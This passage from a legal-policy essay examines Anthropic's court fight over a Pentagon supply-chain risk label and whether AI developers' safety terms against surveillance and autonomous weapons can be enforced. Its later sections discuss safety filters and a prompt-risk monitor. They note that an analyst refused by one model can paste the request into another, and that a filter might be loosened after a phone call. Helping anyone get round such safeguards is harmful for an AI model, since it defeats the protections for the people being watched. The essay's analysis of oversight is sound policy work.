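| March 26 | District court in California | Blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic and the section 3252 label for the time being |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the label under the 2018 law while it heard the case |
| August 27 | District court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and against the same three measures |
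| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the label under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond first. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Her final order still leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

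The appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas read the 2018 act to cover the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. He wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot use models "trapped in amber". He also rejected the free speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term.

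Judge Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, which include "sabotage", and so required deliberate subversion. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts disagree partly because they interpret the same events differently. Hegseth's February 27 post complained about Anthropic's "arrogance" but also demanded full access for every lawful purpose, so each court had some support for its account of his motive. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon would drop Claude, but it does much less to explain the ban on unrelated business, which Lin found no statute allowed.

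On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the court does not appear to have acted on the request by early December. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

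For now the label under the 2018 law stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling lets other agencies use Claude and defense contractors buy it for unrelated work. Even so, news reports in the court record indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

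### Leaving and suing

None of these rulings decides what happens if a government signs a safety term and then breaks it. OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate the contract. Termination works only if the developer can take the model away. Anthropic could not have done so, because it had no access to the copies on the Pentagon's networks. OpenAI hosts its models in the cloud and could cut off access, but Trump's June order is meant to stop suppliers from doing that.

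The government may also refuse to let a supplier leave. In his February post, Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready. She adds that termination comes too late, because the forbidden use has already happened by then.

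A developer could instead stay in the contract and sue. Under an ordinary contract, it first sends a claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency. If the officer rejects the claim, the developer can appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. It usually has to keep working during the dispute, and if it wins, the remedy is usually money.

The Contract Disputes Act does not cover other transaction agreements, so its dispute procedure does not apply to them automatically. The parties can copy the procedure into their agreement, or write a better one that lets the developer suspend a disputed use within a day. If they do neither, the developer might still be able to sue for breach, but it would first have to argue about which court could hear the case and what remedies the developer could seek.

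Money is a poor remedy for a broken safety term, even if the developer wins in court. Suppose an agency uses a model for six months of surveillance that the contract forbids, but pays every invoice on time. The developer has lost almost nothing that a court could measure. The surveillance seriously harms the people being watched, but they usually could not sue under a contract they did not sign.

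Secrecy is another obstacle. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), two companies and the Navy disputed the cancellation of a stealth aircraft contract, and the companies' main argument depended on military secrets. The Supreme Court left both sides where they stood, so the Navy could not recover about $1.35 billion it had already paid, and the companies could not collect the $1.2 billion they claimed. A developer trying to prove how analysts used its model on a classified network could also be left without a remedy, while the agency kept using the model.

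#### When an integrator signs in between

The developer's position is even weaker if it sells through an integrator. According to Lin, the companies whose platforms carried Claude had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. So if a military user broke one of the two bans on one of those platforms, Anthropic's most direct claim would have been against a company like Palantir, which had strong commercial reasons not to confront its customer.

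If the developer's license in the invented example had forbidden the integrator to give the model write access to live records, the integrator would have broken the license on June 1. The agency would not have breached its own agreement, which allowed any lawful purpose. The developer could have sued the integrator, but it could not have learned of the breach until October 30.

A developer that cannot see its model at work has to ask someone, but even asking an integrator can be risky. Media reports in the court record describe Anthropic raising concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon treated such questions as a threat, and Michael's memo cited an episode of this kind as a reason for the label. The memo called the use "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's terms with the main contractor.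 Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the label that the company did not object to the use.

### Three phrases in OpenAI's contract

OpenAI claims that its red lines are more enforceable than Anthropic's were. That claim depends partly on the wording OpenAI published, which bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws".

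The word "intentionally" leaves out the case that worried Amodei, in which the model collects more about Americans than the user meant it to. The next sentence does not cover this case either, because it prohibits only "deliberate" tracking. Tillipman suggests two repairs. The contract could define domestic surveillance to include incidental results the parties can foresee, or it could make those results trigger a procedure. For example, an agency could have to log and review any answer that profiles more than five Americans. A reviewer can count names much more easily than prove what an analyst intended.

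"Consistent with applicable laws" could mean either that the ban agrees with the law or that the ban doesn't forbid surveillance the law allows. Tillipman thinks the structure of the wording points to the second reading, with the Pentagon deciding what the law allows. OpenAI has a fair answer for at least one practice, tracking people through commercially acquired data. Government lawyers have often considered this lawful, but under the next sentence the department understands the ban to cover it. That sentence would have little effect if the phrase exempted everything lawful.

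OpenAI's third claim is that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that a later change in the law would not loosen its limits. The published clauses contain no such sentence. The only rule cited with a full date is Directive 3000.09 (January 25, 2023), and that citation concerns testing. The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies wherever "Department policy requires human control", with no date. An ordinary reader would take that to mean the policy in force when someone uses the model. The full contract may contain a term that fixes all these rules as they stand today, but the public has only OpenAI's description of it.

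A contract can freeze the rules that apply to it, at least in the sense that the government owes damages if it breaks the promise. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised favorable accounting treatment to banks that took over failing savings institutions, and Congress then changed the rules. The Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking the promise. Those banks had lost large sums, but OpenAI would again struggle to show what it had lost if the Pentagon breached their contract by following a looser weapons policy.

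The Pentagon's planned rewrite of Directive 3000.09 may soon test the claim. If the new version requires less testing, then by OpenAI's account its models should still have to meet the 2023 standard, while other companies' models would not. The department would then have to apply two standards or ask OpenAI to amend its contract. If asked, OpenAI would have to decide whether to refuse and risk losing the work.

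### A filter that needs no judge

OpenAI's better argument is that it doesn't need a court, because its safety stack can block a forbidden request immediately. Anthropic's Claude Gov ran a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores. Lin described Anthropic's limits as purely contractual. Tillipman, who is skeptical of most of OpenAI's terms, thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in the deal.

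The filter's weakness is its legal position. The Pentagon may use the model for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI has full discretion over its safety stack. Tillipman asks which term takes precedence when the filter blocks a lawful use, and the published clauses do not settle this. Altman's remarks to his staff suggest that the filter depends on goodwill. He told them "You do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government working with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

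The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this worse, because the majority held that Anthropic might "manipulate" Claude's function even though it could not stop any use of its deployed models. OpenAI runs and updates a filter that refuses requests as they arrive, which seems to fit that definition better than anything Anthropic did. The Pentagon agreed to the filter, so it would be hard to justify labeling OpenAI a risk while relations are good. But the majority's test does not depend on motive, and a secretary who later fell out with OpenAI could cite the filter as the risk.

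Competition among suppliers also weakens safety terms. GenAI.mil offers ChatGPT alongside Gemini and Grok, so an analyst whose request ChatGPT refuses can paste it into another model. Hegseth made the same point about whole companies when he told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. With several suppliers available, the strictest one's limits barely constrain the Pentagon, and they protect the public only as much as the loosest supplier's do.

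That overstates things slightly, because a refusal leaves a record. If OpenAI's cleared staff see that someone has asked for forbidden surveillance, they can raise it with the department, and an inspector general could later look for the same request in other companies' logs. Models also differ in quality, so losing the best one for a task is some disadvantage. The safety stack is therefore useful, and it would be much more useful if every supplier ran one to the same standard, which only the Pentagon or Congress could require.

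### What would settle it

A decision by the full D.C. Circuit, or later the Supreme Court, would settle whether a developer can openly enforce its limits without the government treating it as a security threat. Under Henderson's reading, a developer would risk losing the contract but not its other defense business, while under the majority's, its limits would last only as long as the defense secretary tolerated them. Neither ruling would establish that a court will enforce a safety term, because Anthropic does not appear to have accused the Pentagon of breaking one.

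The full text of a single agreement would show who decides disputes and how quickly, whether the developer may suspend a use during a dispute, whether the filter or the lawful-use clause prevails, and on what date the contract fixes the law. For a model inside Maven, readers would also need the Pentagon's contract with Palantir to see whether it includes the developer's limits.

A recorded breach would be the most convincing evidence, and the easiest to recognize would be a blocked request that officials insisted was lawful. The term held if the department accepted the block or followed any dispute procedure in the contract, but not if OpenAI loosened the filter after a phone call. The Pentagon may already have some of the data needed, in the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitor recorded and Anthropic never saw. An inspector general with the right clearances could read the highest-scoring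 prompts and find out whether anyone had used Claude for either of the two purposes Anthropic had forbidden.
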